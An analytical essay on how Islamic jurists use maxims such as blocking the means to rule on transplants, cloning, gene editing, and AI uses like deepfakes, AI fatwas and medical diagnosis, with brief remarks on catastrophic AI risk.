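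A restriction is easier to justify if permitting the technology may lead to an irreversible disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that jurists restrict ten technologies, that each restriction loses 1 unit of benefit, and that nine of the restrictions turn out to be needless. The total loss is 10 units, so the policy does more harm than good if the tenth restriction prevents a loss of 5 units, but is clearly worthwhile if it prevents a loss of 1,000. A poor record of past warnings is therefore not enough by itself to dismiss a warning about advanced AI. But the example assumes that one warning in ten is real, and we cannot tell from the history of radio and photography whether that is true of AI.

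### Fazal's argument that AI is different

Fazal gives another reason not to rely on the old cases. Early technology extended what people did, and later machines replaced their labour, but people could still believe that reasoning and creativity were uniquely human. Fazal argues that AI challenges that belief and reshapes "the conditions of knowledge production, social life, and ethical responsibility", whereas earlier inventions mainly helped people communicate and calculate.

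On this basis, Fazal criticises muftis who call AI a neutral tool that is good or bad depending on its use. In Fazal's view, they ask whether its output is accurate or permissible but pay too little attention to the companies that build it, the way of life it encourages, and what happens to juristic reasoning when a machine does it. Fazal thinks this reasoning has to remain the work of people who live in a community and answer to it.

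The last point identifies a real difference. Jurists in the earlier disputes asked whether a device could carry a witness's report or an imam's voice, while with AI they also have to ask whether it can do the jurist's own work. The rest of the argument distinguishes AI from older technology less clearly. Fazal cites the historian Melvin Kranzberg's law that technology is neither good nor bad, nor neutral, but Kranzberg meant this to apply to all technology, including the loudspeaker. Worries about authority also predate AI. Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad, warned in 2025 that programmed muftis threaten to replace scholars, but if Busbecq was right, sixteenth-century Ottomans feared something similar from public clocks.

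Fazal is mainly concerned with knowledge and authority. The article mentions that some people call AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" but does not examine that claim. Two other differences matter more to someone worried about catastrophe, but applying them to the juristic record goes beyond what Fazal or the earlier jurists wrote.

One difference is that AI systems can act. A press prints the page a printer has set, but an AI agent given a goal chooses its own steps, which may include some nobody expected. Al-Hamami's comparison of a camera to a lion was strained, because a camera does nothing until someone presses the shutter. The lion suits an AI agent much better. By his reasoning, a developer who releases a dangerous agent could not escape blame by saying that the agent did the damage.

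The other difference is that some AI mistakes may be permanent. If thousands of people download a model and its developer then discovers that it helps them make weapons, the developer cannot get every copy back. If people lost control of a very capable system, they might have no chance to correct the error. Most AI mistakes can be corrected, however. When a chatbot misquotes a hadith, its developer can fix the error much as a printer corrects a misprint, and the proofreaders that Abdullah Efendi wanted are a sensible model for preventing such errors. That model does not suit a system that people might be unable to switch off, because proofreading works only if someone can still stop the printing.

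## Rulings on cloning, genetic engineering and organ transplants

Medical technology gave jurists harder cases than printing or radio, because a mistaken ruling could lead to a patient's death or harm children not yet born. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy allowed organ transplants in 1988 under strict conditions. In 1997 it banned human cloning, which nobody had yet done. In 2013 it allowed gene therapy for patients but not changes that their descendants would inherit.

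### Organ transplants

Transplants conflict with several old prohibitions. One hadith forbids breaking a dead person's bones, and others forbid mutilation and hair extensions. Many jurists add that people do not own their bodies and so cannot give parts of them away. In *Organ Donation and Transplantation in Islam*, the Bradford mufti Butt examines these objections and several others, including the impurity of severed flesh, the possibility that the dead feel pain, and blocking the means.

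The council did not answer such objections one by one. In Resolution 26 (1/4), which it adopted in Jeddah on 6–11 February 1988, it sorted transplants by where the organ comes from and what the donor loses. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *A Human receiving the Organs of another Human, Dead or Alive* (1988) gives these rulings:

| Donor | Organ or tissue | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | Skin, bone or veins moved within the body | Allowed if the benefit outweighs the harm |
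| Living person | Blood or skin, which grow back | Allowed if the donor is legally competent |
| Living person | Cornea of an eye that surgeons had to remove anyway | Allowed |
| Living person | Heart, or any organ the donor needs to stay alive | Forbidden |
| Living person | Both corneas, or any organ whose loss ends a basic function | Forbidden |
| Living person | An organ whose loss reduces a basic function | Left open |
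| Dead person | An organ that saves a life or restores a basic function | Allowed with permission |

The council did not cite the maxim that nobody may remove a harm by inflicting a similar one, but its rules for living donors follow that maxim closely. Taking a healthy person's heart would save the patient by killing the donor, and taking both corneas would cure one person's blindness by blinding another. The ban on such donations has no exception for saving more people, so surgeons could not kill one donor to save five patients, even if the donor volunteered. A single kidney seems to fall in the category the council left open, since the donor loses it permanently but can live with the other one.

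Taking organs from the dead is easier to justify, because harm to a corpse is less serious than the death of a patient. The donor may give permission before death, or the heirs may give it afterwards. If the body can't be identified or there are no heirs, the authorities may give permission. Nobody may sell an organ. In a later resolution, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy also forbade aborting a fetus to obtain its organs, which removes a motive for abortion that transplants might otherwise have created.

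Some jurists still reject organ transplants. Muhammad Shafi, the mufti who changed his mind about loudspeakers, opposed transplanting human organs because he thought it violated human dignity and gave away what belongs to God. Butt replies that the body is subject to both the individual's right and God's right, and he takes God's right to mean the public interest. In his view, people may decide what to do with their bodies unless the two rights conflict, so their lack of full ownership does not forbid a transplant that serves the public and helps the recipient more than it hurts the donor. He also accepts the arguments for transplants from necessity and from the lesser of two evils.

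In 1995, a British Muslim council argued for transplants by claiming that Islam obliges the sick to seek treatment. Butt rejects this claim. He says most jurists treat medicine as permitted or preferable, and that it becomes a duty only when success is certain or of dominant probability. He does not think transplants meet that standard.

A jurist may also reject a transplant because he disagrees about what counts as death. The council recognised two forms of death, the irreversible end of all brain function and the irreversible end of heartbeat and breathing. The 1995 fatwa accepted the death of the brain stem alone. Butt answers that doctors may determine the signs of death, but that what death is remains a philosophical question. If a patient on a ventilator is still alive, the surgeon who removes the heart kills him, and the equal-harm maxim forbids the operation. A jurist could therefore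 accept every maxim the council relied on and still reject many transplants.

Butt wrote his opinion at the request of Amjid Ali, who led a transplant project for Britain's health service. Ali spent more than 23 years on dialysis before a nephew gave him a kidney in 2011. He blames the long wait partly on a shortage of donors from his ethnic community, and reports that many British Muslims believe donation conflicts with their faith. For 22 years, Butt had told people that scholars disagreed and that they could follow either view.

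### Banning human cloning in advance

In February 1997, scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Jurists and scientists met in Casablanca that June, and the council of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy ruled on human cloning at its Jeddah session of 28 June to 3 July. The Academy's *Human Cloning* (1997) numbers the ruling Resolution 94 (2/10), though Islamic Law Blog's *Does Islamic Law Support Human Cloning?* (2019) calls it 100/2/10.

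The council described two methods of cloning. In one, scientists split an early embryo to produce identical twins. In the other, which produced Dolly, they replace an egg's nucleus with one from a body cell. The council said it knew of no attempt to use the second method on humans. It forbade both methods for humans, along with any other way of multiplying people, but allowed cloning and genetic engineering in microbes, plants and animals if they served the public and prevented harm.

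Some religious scholars would have preferred not to discuss human cloning at all. Ghaly (2015), in *Biomedical Scientists as Co-Muftis*, explains that many of them despise inventing problems to rule on, because it takes time from existing ones. The Egyptian gynaecologist Hassan Hathout expected this objection and wrote a paper to persuade them. The Syrian physician Haytham al-Khayyat argued that much of what people considered imaginary would soon be real.

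In its preamble, the council said that science must not violate a person's identity, use people for experiments, destabilise the social structure, or destroy parenthood and marriage. The council also invoked the five protected interests, which include offspring, and separately banned any third party from contributing an egg, sperm, womb or cell to a couple's reproduction. It did not mention birth defects, the harm that would have been easiest to support with evidence from animal experiments. *A Critical Evaluation of the Fatawa on Human Cloning* (Kiyani, Hashmi and Munir, 2020) summarises a Saudi fatwa that does cite them.

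#### How much depended on blocking the means

The council's resolution urged Muslim countries to pass laws closing "all direct and indirect channels" to foreign institutions that might use them for cloning experiments, but it did not name blocking the means. Individual jurists did. *A Critique of Islamic Arguments on Human Cloning* (Sekaleshfar, 2010) quotes a Sheikh al-Furfoor, who applied the doctrine even to cloning that used only a married couple's own cells, because a small opening might let in serious dangers. Yusuf al-Qaradawi, one of the best-known Sunni jurists of his time, feared that cloning would undermine marriage and encourage homosexuality.

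Al-Furfoor's example shows where the doctrine mattered most. If cloning requires a stranger's egg, jurists can forbid it directly, as they forbid egg donation. That objection doesn't apply to a married couple who use the husband's cell and the wife's egg. To forbid cloning in their case, jurists need either another direct objection, such as human dignity, or a prediction about what would follow from allowing it.

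Sekaleshfar makes three criticisms of the prediction. Almost any lawful act can lead to sin if one looks far enough ahead; for example, a beggar may spend a gift on drugs. Jurists have no agreed procedure for deciding when the danger is great enough. They may also treat anything new as a dangerous precedent. He adds that gay couples who want children have simpler options than expensive cloning.

Sekaleshfar's first criticism targets a looser doctrine than the classical one. He assumes that jurists forbid selling grapes whenever the buyer might make wine, but even al-Shatibi, a Maliki, permitted acts that seldom do harm. The other two criticisms are fair. The council's 1995 test depends partly on how often a means leads to evil, and in 1997 there were no human cases to count. The test also compares harm with benefit, which would better support the ban because few people needed cloning, but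 the council did not mention this comparison.

Sekaleshfar is less convincing about lineage. He says that laboratories can avoid mixing up different people's cells by labeling their containers. This deals with accidents, but a clone's parentage would be unclear even if nobody made a mistake. A man's clone would be his genetic twin, so jurists would have to decide whether the child was his son or his brother before they could settle inheritance and marriage. Kiyani and colleagues report that Jordan's fatwa authority counted this dispute over the clone's status against cloning.

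In 1997 nobody knew whether anyone would clone a human, but if someone did, the problem of parentage was certain to follow. It was uncertain whether cloning would destroy marriage, as was claimed, even if someone did clone a human. The ban on human cloning is therefore a good precedent for acting before a harm occurs, but a weaker one for acting on a harm that might not follow even if the technology arrived.

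#### Ruling before the uses were known

The World Medical Association's *WMA Resolution on Cloning* (1997) was milder. That May, it asked doctors and researchers to abstain voluntarily from cloning until others had fully considered the scientific, ethical and legal issues. The association withdrew the request in 2005. The council set no end point for its ban, but promised to monitor cloning and any new discovery in the field with the Kuwait-based Islamic Organization for Medical Sciences.

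In 1998 scientists isolated human embryonic stem cells, which made it plausible that cloning could be used to produce tissue for a patient rather than to create a child. About Islam's *Therapeutic Cloning Advances in the Muslim World* reports that the European Council for Fatwa and Research took up this therapeutic use in 2003, after the 1997 conferences had left it open. According to Kiyani and colleagues, the council allowed cloning to make healthy organs, but not with embryos of 40 days or more. Egypt's fatwa authority also allowed what it called "partial" cloning for organs. Yet most of the fatwas Kiyani and colleagues examined do not distinguish between cloning a person and cloning tissue.

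A common danger of ruling early is that people will apply the ruling too broadly. The council defined cloning as giving birth to living beings, which did not cover a technique that produces only a kidney. A patient who read "cloning is forbidden" in a newspaper would probably have missed the difference.

### Gene therapy and inherited changes

The council of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy ruled on human cloning less than five months after the announcement of Dolly, but took fifteen years to rule on genetic engineering. It postponed a decision in *Heredity, Genetic Engineering, and the Human Genome* (1998), Resolution 105 (8/11), and again in *Genetic Engineering and the Human Genome from an Islamic Perspective* (2012), Resolution 193 (8/20), when it also ordered a specialist seminar. It ruled in Riyadh in November 2013 with *Heredity, Genetic Engineering and Human Genome* (2013),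 Resolution 203 (9/21), which is much more detailed than the ruling on cloning.

The council called reading the human genome a communal duty because it helps doctors diagnose and prevent disease. However, the risks and benefits must be assessed before any research or treatment involving a person's genome, and the person or a guardian must first consent to the analysis. People may choose not to learn their results.

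The council then divided gene therapy by the cells it changes. Somatic cells are the ordinary cells of the body, and changes to them normally end with the patient. Doctors may treat them if four main conditions hold:

- The treatment must not do more harm than the disease.
- It must be likely to cure the patient or relieve pain.
- There must be no alternative.
- Experienced and honest specialists must carry it out.

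Germline changes, which alter reproductive cells, can pass to children and grandchildren. The council allowed doctors to test these cells for disease but prohibited treating them "in their present form", because of the danger and the risk of mixing lineages. It prohibited enhancement, such as altering someone's appearance without medical need, because it considered this a change to God's creation. It allowed genetic engineering of plants and animals if it did no harm "sooner or later".

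The words "in their present form" suggest that the council might reconsider. Editing an embryo from a married couple's own egg and sperm would not mix lineages, so the remaining objection would be danger. That objection would weaken as the technique became safer.

In 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts and changes DNA at chosen places. The council of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy took up the subject in Dubai on 4–6 November 2019. Its *Resolution No. 235 (6/24) on the Human Genome and Future Bioengineering* (2019) allowed genome editing to treat or prevent genetic disease, provided that medical authorities accredited it as safe and effective and strict regulation prevented abuse. The resolution also confirmed the 2013 resolution. It is unclear from the two texts whether a couple could lawfully edit an embryo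 to prevent disease once the technique was safe, because the 2019 text permits prevention but the 2013 text prohibits germline treatment.

The council was firmer about mitochondrial replacement, which combines a mother's nuclear DNA with a healthy egg from another woman so that the child avoids an incurable disease. It prohibited the procedure for confusing kinship. Making the procedure safer could not answer that objection, and the council did not weigh the objection against the child's illness.

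More recently, Muhsin, Awang and Chin have also judged CRISPR by the legal maxims and the aims of the law, in *Ethical Considerations in Human Genome Editing*. The Somali National News Agency reported that the council's 2025 session, which produced the resolution on AI, also had genetically modified animal foods and laboratory-grown meat on its agenda.

### Why the rulings differ

The council never set out a common test for these technologies. Comparing them on four points nevertheless explains much of the difference:

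| | Transplant | Human cloning | Somatic gene therapy | Germline change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood of harm** | Known from past operations | No human cases in 1997 | Doctors can study it in patients | Largely unknown in 2013 |
| **Reversibility** | A donor cannot regain a lost organ | Nobody can undo a child's origin | Often permanent, but normally ends with the patient | Can pass to descendants |
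| **Alternatives** | Sometimes dialysis, often none | Fertility treatment within marriage | Allowed only if there is none | Testing embryos before implantation |
| **Consent** | Donor, heirs or authorities | The clone cannot consent | Patient or guardian | Descendants cannot consent |

The American Medical Association (2022) similarly warns that germline therapy may have unpredictable and irreversible effects on later generations. But irreversibility alone cannot explain the rulings, because a transplant from a living donor may be irreversible too. It matters more that the donor can agree to the loss and that surgeons know roughly what it will be.

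Alternatives also help explain why the council could be strict about the germline. In the same resolution, it let couples test embryos to avoid passing on many genetic diseases. A ban harms patients much less when another lawful method provides most of the same benefit.

The argument from consent is harder to apply to cloning. No child consents to being conceived, so a clone's lack of consent matters only if cloning harms the child. None of the four points explains the ban on mitochondrial replacement as well as lineage does. When a procedure affected lineage, the council treated it as prohibited and did not weigh its likely harms against its likely benefits.

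### Scientists as "co-muftis"

All these rulings depended on medical facts that the jurists could not check themselves. Ghaly divides issuing a fatwa into an informative part, which establishes what the thing is, and a normative part, which derives the ruling. Jurists have almost always agreed that outside experts may help with the informative part. Only jurists were supposed to do the normative part, but Ghaly argues that scientists have taken on so much of it since the 1980s that they have become "co-muftis".

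Jurists were repeating their experts' mistakes long before that. Medieval jurists needed a maximum length for pregnancy to decide whether a dead or divorced man had fathered a child. Several quoted the physician Avicenna (d. 1037), who had heard from someone he trusted that a woman gave birth after four years to a child with teeth. Hanafis set the limit at two years, and others at five or more. Ibn al-Arabi mocked fellow Malikis who said nine months. At a seminar of the Kuwaiti organisation in the 1980s, physicians explained that the placenta can feed a fetus for about 42 weeks. The participants set the limit at 330 days, which left a margin for rare cases.

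The same organisation's seminar on transplants in October 1989 produced two more errors. Bakr Abu Zayd, then head of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, wrote about babies born with anencephaly, a condition in which most of the brain is missing. He took the Arabic term to mean a child with no head, and reasoned that if such a child could live for days, a patient whose brain stem alone had died must be alive. Physicians pointed out that these babies have a working brain stem, which is why they breathe.

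Muhammad al-Ashqar, a Jordanian scholar, argued that a transplanted testicle belongs to the recipient, so any children would be his. About ten scientists told him that the testicle would keep producing the donor's sperm. He asked whether surgeons could empty it first, and the scientists said this would make no difference. He withdrew his opinion in a postscript, and the council prohibited such transplants in March 1990.

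In each case the jurist reasoned competently from a false premise, and direct contact with experts revealed the error. Besides supplying facts, physicians helped choose which questions the councils discussed, and at a 1985 seminar on the beginning of life they held half the seats on the drafting committee. A neurologist there reinterpreted a famous hadith to place the soul's arrival at 84 days of pregnancy instead of the usual 120. None of the religious scholars had heard this reading before, and none criticised it. Al-Qaradawi, the chair, eventually asked two of the doctors to stop pressing the scholars to accept their opinions.

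Some scholars wanted doctors to provide information but not interpret scripture. Isam al-Shirbini, an Egyptian physician, replied that neither group could understand the whole issue without the other, and that a Muslim doctor was entitled to examine the evidence for a ruling. By contrast, Jordan's fatwa on cloning let only religious scholars define benefit and harm, on the grounds that doctors and drug companies saw them from a business point of view. That rule protects a council from commercial interests, but if it had meant that nobody was entitled to tell al-Ashqar what harm the operation would do, his mistake would have gone uncorrected.

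A council cannot solve the problem simply by separating facts from values. In an essay for Contending Modernities' *Muslim Jurists’ Contribution to Islamic Bioethics*, Ghaly writes that biomedical information is often value-laden and that scientists bring the biases of their disciplines. When experts disagreed, jurists tended to trust whoever could cite American or European research. In the 1985 dispute, the neurologist supported his view with 21 such sources, most of which the jurists could not read.

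### What carries over to AI

Fazal counts these medical debates among the precedents for juristic work on AI. Neither Fazal nor the council applies them to catastrophic risk, so doing that goes beyond both sources.

The cloning resolution shows that a council can permit one use of a technology and forbid another. In its 2025 resolution, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy instead permitted AI as a whole, subject to six conditions. It could have ruled separately on, say, a system that reads X-rays and a system that copies itself onto other computers, but a general-purpose model may be able to do both. The separation was imperfect for cloning too, because scientists who learn to clone sheep acquire much of the skill needed to clone people. The council accepted that risk and relied on laws and monitoring.

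The medical resolutions also set stricter conditions than the one on AI. Genome editing must be accredited as safe and effective before doctors use it, and research on a person's genome requires a prior risk assessment. Both rules put the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed, while the AI resolution does not settle who bears it. A council that wanted to treat a dangerous AI system like a new gene therapy could require proof of safety in advance. However, medicine already had authorities able to test treatments, whereas authorities overseeing AI would need reliable tests for behaviour that may appear only after release.

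The cloning ban is a precedent against the objection that jurists should never rule on a harm that has not happened. But it was unusually easy to impose, because nobody depended on human cloning, doctors elsewhere were calling for restraint, and jurists could identify the problem of lineage without a forecast. A ban on advanced AI would take something away from people who want it, and would rest on a forecast that experts dispute.

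That dispute makes the choice of experts especially important. The physicians could show al-Ashqar that he was wrong because they agreed about how testicles work. AI researchers disagree about how likely people are to lose control of advanced systems, and many work for companies that sell AI. A council could become too optimistic if it invited only those companies' engineers, or too pessimistic if it invited only their critics. It would do better to hear both groups and ask each what evidence would change their minds.

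## AI uses that jurists have restricted as means to harm

Blocking the means ought to be easier to apply to AI than to human cloning, which the International Islamic Fiqh Academy banned when there were no human cases to study. AI has already produced wrong diagnoses, faked videos and bad answers to religious questions, so jurists can investigate how often a lawful use leads to something forbidden. In the main studies they rarely do so, and instead tend to name a harm, cite a maxim and restrict the use. Their arguments are most convincing when a text already forbids the conduct they describe.

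### Al-Ahidab's cases

Al-Ahidab, who teaches legal theory at Majmaah University in Saudi Arabia, covers the widest range of uses. Qassim University's journal published her study in March 2026. Like the council that adopted Resolution 258, she presumes that a new technology is permissible. She then asks whether each use threatens one of the five protected interests, among which she lists honour instead of offspring.

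| Use | Harm she fears | Ruling | Evidence of likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital fatwas | Unqualified or anonymous people mislead Muslims about their religion | Forbidden when violations become common | No count of bad fatwas |
| Medical diagnosis | A wrong diagnosis injures or kills a patient | Allowed as a doctor's aid, forbidden as a replacement | No error rates |
| Surgical robots | A fault or mistake injures or kills a patient | Allowed under a surgeon's supervision | Examples of failures, but no rates |
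| Assistants that do mental work | Users cheat, or their minds stagnate | Allowed as help, forbidden to anyone who relies on them completely | None |
| Deepfakes | Defamation, sexual humiliation, extortion | Forbidden, with exceptions such as medical training | A statement that most faked material is pornographic |
| Recommendation systems | Fake popularity or reviews trick buyers | Allowed if the data are honest | An observation that some systems do this |

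By "digital fatwa" she mostly means an answer that a human mufti gives online or on air, so this case is less about AI than its name suggests. She names algorithms working without religious oversight as only one cause of the confusion. But her reasoning about likelihood is clearest here. Nobody can see a publisher's intentions, so she follows al-Shatibi's account of Malik and looks at how often harm results. She would block online fatwas if they often lead people into forbidden acts, and lift the ban if they later seldom do.

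This rule is useful because it makes clear what evidence would change the ruling. Al-Ahidab does not say how common bad fatwas are now or who should count them. She gives the example of closing the account of an anonymous person who posts fatwas without knowledge. Justifying that measure hardly requires a count, because she also cites Quran 17:36, which forbids people to pursue what they have no knowledge of.

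She sets out al-Shatibi's four grades near the start of the study but never assigns a case to any of them. She does use the language of dominant probability, saying, for example, that a recommendation system becomes forbidden if it will probably lead to harm. But she doesn't show that harm is probable.

Surgical robots show why the grade matters. Al-Ahidab mentions a system that froze during an operation, internal burns from an electrical fault in an instrument, and mistakes by surgeons with too little training. If such failures injure one patient in 10,000, al-Shatibi would presumably have called the harm rare and permitted the operation, but he would have forbidden it if they injured most patients. Her examples give little support to her remedy, a supervising surgeon. A machine can freeze or short-circuit under supervision, and surgeons made the other mistakes.

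She adds that if human doctors make mistakes, unsupervised robots will make worse ones. This does not follow, because either could prove more accurate. In Microsoft's study of diagnosis, for example, the AI system was right more often than the physicians. The study did not involve surgery or test whether a doctor who supervises such a system corrects its errors or introduces new ones. A jurist would need to know the effect of supervision before making it a condition.

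Al-Ahidab's ruling on mental assistants combines a direct prohibition with a prediction. A student who submits a machine's essay as his own is cheating, which a hadith condemns. The prediction is that heavy users will lose the ability to think, and she cites no study of this. She even forbids these assistants to people who only fear becoming dependent on them. This threshold is very low, but it is easier to accept here than it would be for a general ban, because each person judges his own weakness and restricts only himself.

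Her ruling on deepfakes changes between the body of the study and its conclusion. In the body, she calls a ban the safer course even though the technique has benefits, but makes exceptions for uses such as simulated patients in medical training. In the conclusion, she forbids deepfakes only when people misuse them. A film studio that alters an actor's lips to match a dubbed translation, with his consent, would need an exception under the first ruling but not under the second.

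Al-Ahidab's strongest ruling is on recommendation systems. The Prophet forbade *najash*, pretending to want goods to drive up the price. A shop that labels a product its best seller when nobody has bought it deceives customers in much the same way. Al-Ahidab treats prohibiting such labels as blocking the means, but she does not need the doctrine, because the false label is already a forbidden deception.

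### Her six controls

Al-Ahidab ends with six controls on the use of AI:

1. **Purpose:** the technology must serve a lawful end.
2. **Privacy:** nobody may track people without their explicit consent or sell their personal information.
3. **Content:** filters must block indecent material and material contrary to Islamic belief.
4. **Protected interests:** AI must not harm religion, life, intellect, honour or property.
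5. **Transparency and accountability:** users must know when an answer comes from a machine, and developers must explain their systems and correct errors.
6. **Gradual introduction and review:** religious and scientific bodies must assess major projects before launch.

Several of these are alternatives to prohibition, but she does not apply them to her cases. For example, she does not ask whether a visible label would prevent enough of the harm from deepfakes to make a ban unnecessary.

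The sixth control is the most useful for dangerous systems. Al-Ahidab justifies it on the grounds that some harms are hard to treat once a technology has spread. That reasoning would apply even more strongly to a system that humans might lose control of, though her examples all concern present uses. She uses the word "gradual" but describes no stages. Adding them could also supply some of the missing evidence. For example, a hospital might use a surgical robot under close supervision for its first 500 operations, publish a record of any injuries, and relax supervision only if the results were good enough.

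### Mohammed's ban on deepfakes

Mohammed (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Between Public Interest and Close Loophole*, examines only deepfakes and gives more attention to their benefits. They can produce scans for training doctors, restore a voice to patients who have lost theirs to cancer, and improve films and customer service. As examples of harm, she describes a 17-year-old Egyptian girl who killed herself in 2021 after fabricated sexual material of her appeared online, and a fraudster in China who obtained 4.3 million yuan by imitating a victim's friend on a video call.

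One of the two tests Mohammed applies to deepfakes is unrestricted public interest (*maslaha mursala*), which lets jurists base a ruling on a benefit that no text specifically endorses or rejects. The benefit must be real, serve people generally, and agree with the texts and aims of the law. She thinks deepfakes fail this test because they spread lies, their medical uses help only particular patients, and their other uses are unnecessary.

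The objection that medical uses of deepfakes, such as a voice for a cancer patient, help only particular people also applies to nearly every operation and medicine. Failing to serve the public interest would not make deepfakes forbidden anyway, because Mohammed accepts that things are permissible until evidence shows otherwise. Her ban therefore depends on blocking the means.

For that test she adopts demanding conditions from the jurist Ali al-Qaradaghi. The means must lead to harm often, and either certainly or probably. The harm must outweigh the benefit. Jurists must establish both points through scientific studies rather than guesswork. Unless the harm is certain and strong, they should call the act discouraged rather than forbidden.

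Mohammed does not meet these conditions. She cites reports that most faked material is pornographic, which is some evidence of frequent misuse and more than al-Ahidab offers about surgery. But she gives no figure and cites no study that compares harmful uses with beneficial ones. She forbids future uses as well as present ones, while conceding that nobody can predict all the harms. No study could show that uses that do not yet exist will probably do more harm than good. She also recommends outlawing deepfake software. One of her stated aims was to find alternative technologies that keep the benefits, but she proposes none.

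She says her conclusion agrees with Egypt's fatwa authority, but the rulings she quotes are narrower. The authority forbade people to fabricate clips of others doing or saying things they never did or said. In a separate statement, it allowed software that animates old photographs, even of the dead, as long as users do not mock the person, deceive anyone or cause harm. The authority judged the technique by how it is used, so it did not have to predict what every future user would do with it.

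### The Yaqeen Institute's balancing method

AbuTaleb and colleagues offer a more systematic approach, which they call the jurisprudence of balancing (*fiqh al-muwazanat*). It applies only when the law does not already clearly forbid an act. They distinguish three kinds of balancing:

- **Benefits against benefits.** A Muslim school can afford either personalised AI tutoring or AI tools that help preserve Arabic.
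- **Harms against harms.** A government must either ban facial recognition, which may help find missing children, or allow it and risk the kind of surveillance that China has used against Uyghurs.
- **Benefits against harms.** The same social media algorithms connect Muslims with scholars and spread misinformation about Islam.

Anyone doing the balancing must meet five conditions. They must know the law's aims and maxims, and check that the case belongs in the legal category proposed for it. They must also understand how the technology works in practice, consider its long-term consequences (the step at which blocking the means applies), and set priorities. AbuTaleb and colleagues acknowledge that the list is modern, though each condition has classical roots.

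#### The case of AI fatwas

Their worked example is whether AI should issue fatwas. The benefits they list include access for Muslims who live far from any qualified scholar. An AI can also adjust its answer to the questioner's school and level of knowledge, search a vast literature, and repeat settled rulings consistently. The harms they list include errors, bias from mostly Western training data, the lack of spiritual insight, and the loss of scholars' authority.

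The paper cites tests of legal AI tools in early 2024, which found that the tools made things up in 17 to 34 per cent of cases. Newer models rarely invent citations, but they still misread a case's context or apply a precedent where it does not fit. These figures come from general legal research, and the paper gives no error rate for AI fatwas or for human muftis.

AbuTaleb and colleagues then class easier access to fatwas as an improvement (*tahsiniyyat*), the lowest of the jurists' three levels of interest, and protecting religion from false guidance as a necessity. They also distinguish issuing a ruling from passing on an established one, which even a child can do by reading aloud from a book. They conclude that AI may retrieve settled rulings, help scholars with research and teach basic principles with clear disclaimers, but may not issue fatwas by itself or apply general rules to someone's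 personal circumstances.

Much depends on how they classify access. They observe that for many Muslims the practical alternative to an AI's answer is no guidance at all. For them, access might be closer to a necessity, since religion is the first of the interests the law protects. Someone who has nobody to ask may also guess wrongly or follow one of the anonymous accounts that worry al-Ahidab.

This could reverse the result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI answers 15 per cent of personal questions wrongly, a qualified scholar 5 per cent, and people without a scholar 40 per cent. If everyone switches to the AI, people who had a scholar get worse answers and the others get better ones. Total errors fall if more than about 29 per cent of questioners had no scholar to ask. A jurist who wanted to minimise false guidance would then allow the AI, citing the same aim of preserving religion.

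AbuTaleb and colleagues have two replies to this kind of argument. First, they argue that widespread use would gradually weaken scholarship itself, a harm that a count of wrong answers leaves out. This is plausible, but it is another prediction without a measured likelihood. Second, they argue that a scholar forms an intention, can explain how he reached a ruling, and answers for it to God and the community, whereas a model can do none of this. If they are right, even a model that never made a mistake could not issue a fatwa. This is their best argument, and it makes most of the balancing unnecessary. But it does not show that a Muslim with no scholar to consult must ignore the model's answer rather than treat it as fallible information.

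They do consider having AI assist human scholars, as an alternative to both a ban and full automation. This could also reach isolated Muslims if it let each scholar answer many more questions.

### Whether the maxims could support the opposite rulings

The maxims leave jurists similar freedom over AI diagnosis. Al-Ahidab says that it can help in areas short of specialists, but the medical supervision she requires would be hardest to provide there. A jurist in such an area could appeal to opening the means and permit unsupervised diagnosis, because some patients would otherwise get no diagnosis. Both jurists would cite the preservation of life. They would disagree about how often the AI errs and what happens to patients without it, which cannot be learned from the maxims.

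Scholars of Islam disagree about AI muftis. Abdelnour (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology*, reports that Shoaib Malik is open to an "iMufti" that might enrich Islamic law if people manage it critically, while Yaqub Chaudhary fears that algorithms will displace reliance on God. Abdelnour denies that AI can have a mufti's authority, because it lacks the necessary training and moral integrity. They disagree mostly about what knowledge and authority are, so agreeing on the maxims would not settle the dispute.

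A defender of the maxims can reply that they are supposed to structure judgment, not replace it. AbuTaleb and colleagues warn specialists against using their framework without wider scholarship, and tell non-specialists not to draw conclusions from it alone. Al-Ahidab likewise describes blocking the means as a flexible framework that balances benefit and harm. Secular law also has flexible standards. Two judges can disagree about whether a driver was negligent, but both still have to ask what a careful driver would have done.

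The reply is correct but incomplete. The maxims exclude some answers, since no reasonable reading of them permits fabricated pornography of a real woman. They also direct jurists to the right questions about likelihood, severity and alternatives. But a judge who finds a driver negligent must cite a specific fact, such as the driver's speed or the state of the brakes. A jurist who restricts a use of AI should likewise say how often it does harm, compared with what, and why a milder measure would fail. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether he derived the ruling from the maxim or used the maxim to justify a ruling he had already chosen.

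‘Alī, in *Applying the Principle of Sadd al-Dharā’i‘ (Blocking the Means)*, comes closer to this standard, though he gives no rates either and writes more about online crime than AI. He would not forbid all photography or messaging to prevent blackmail, because he holds that a remote possibility of harm cannot justify a general ban. He would strictly forbid tools designed to steal private images, restrict and monitor platforms that people mostly use to lure victims, and only advise caution about ordinary practices. He also distinguishes the blackmailer from people who knowingly help him and from a company whose general service the blackmailer uses.

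His scheme would extend easily to deepfakes. The state could ban an application built to undress people in photographs, require general face-swapping services to label their output and remove abuse quickly, and leave the dubbing studio alone. A regulator would still need evidence to classify a particular service, but a mistake about one service would not deprive a cancer patient of his voice.

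## Whether catastrophe from advanced AI is too speculative to act on

Jurists can collect evidence about deepfakes, but they have no past cases of people losing control of a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, because nobody has built one. Some of the researchers closest to the technology nevertheless put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. Jurists would class a 10 per cent chance as mere conjecture on their scale of likelihood, but hardly anyone would board an aeroplane with that chance of crashing.

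### What Muslim scholars have written

Most Muslim writing on superintelligence is theology or social criticism, and very little of it uses the maxims on harm. *Answering Divine Love* (2023) starts from the Quranic scene in which the angels ask God why he would create humans. Sunni commentators answered that humans had special knowledge and would be stewards of the earth. A superintelligence could take over both roles, so the article looks for a better answer in the Sufi thinker Ibn al-Arabi (d. 1240), not the Maliki jurist of the same name. The article discusses what makes humans distinctive but doesn't address whether anyone may build such a machine.

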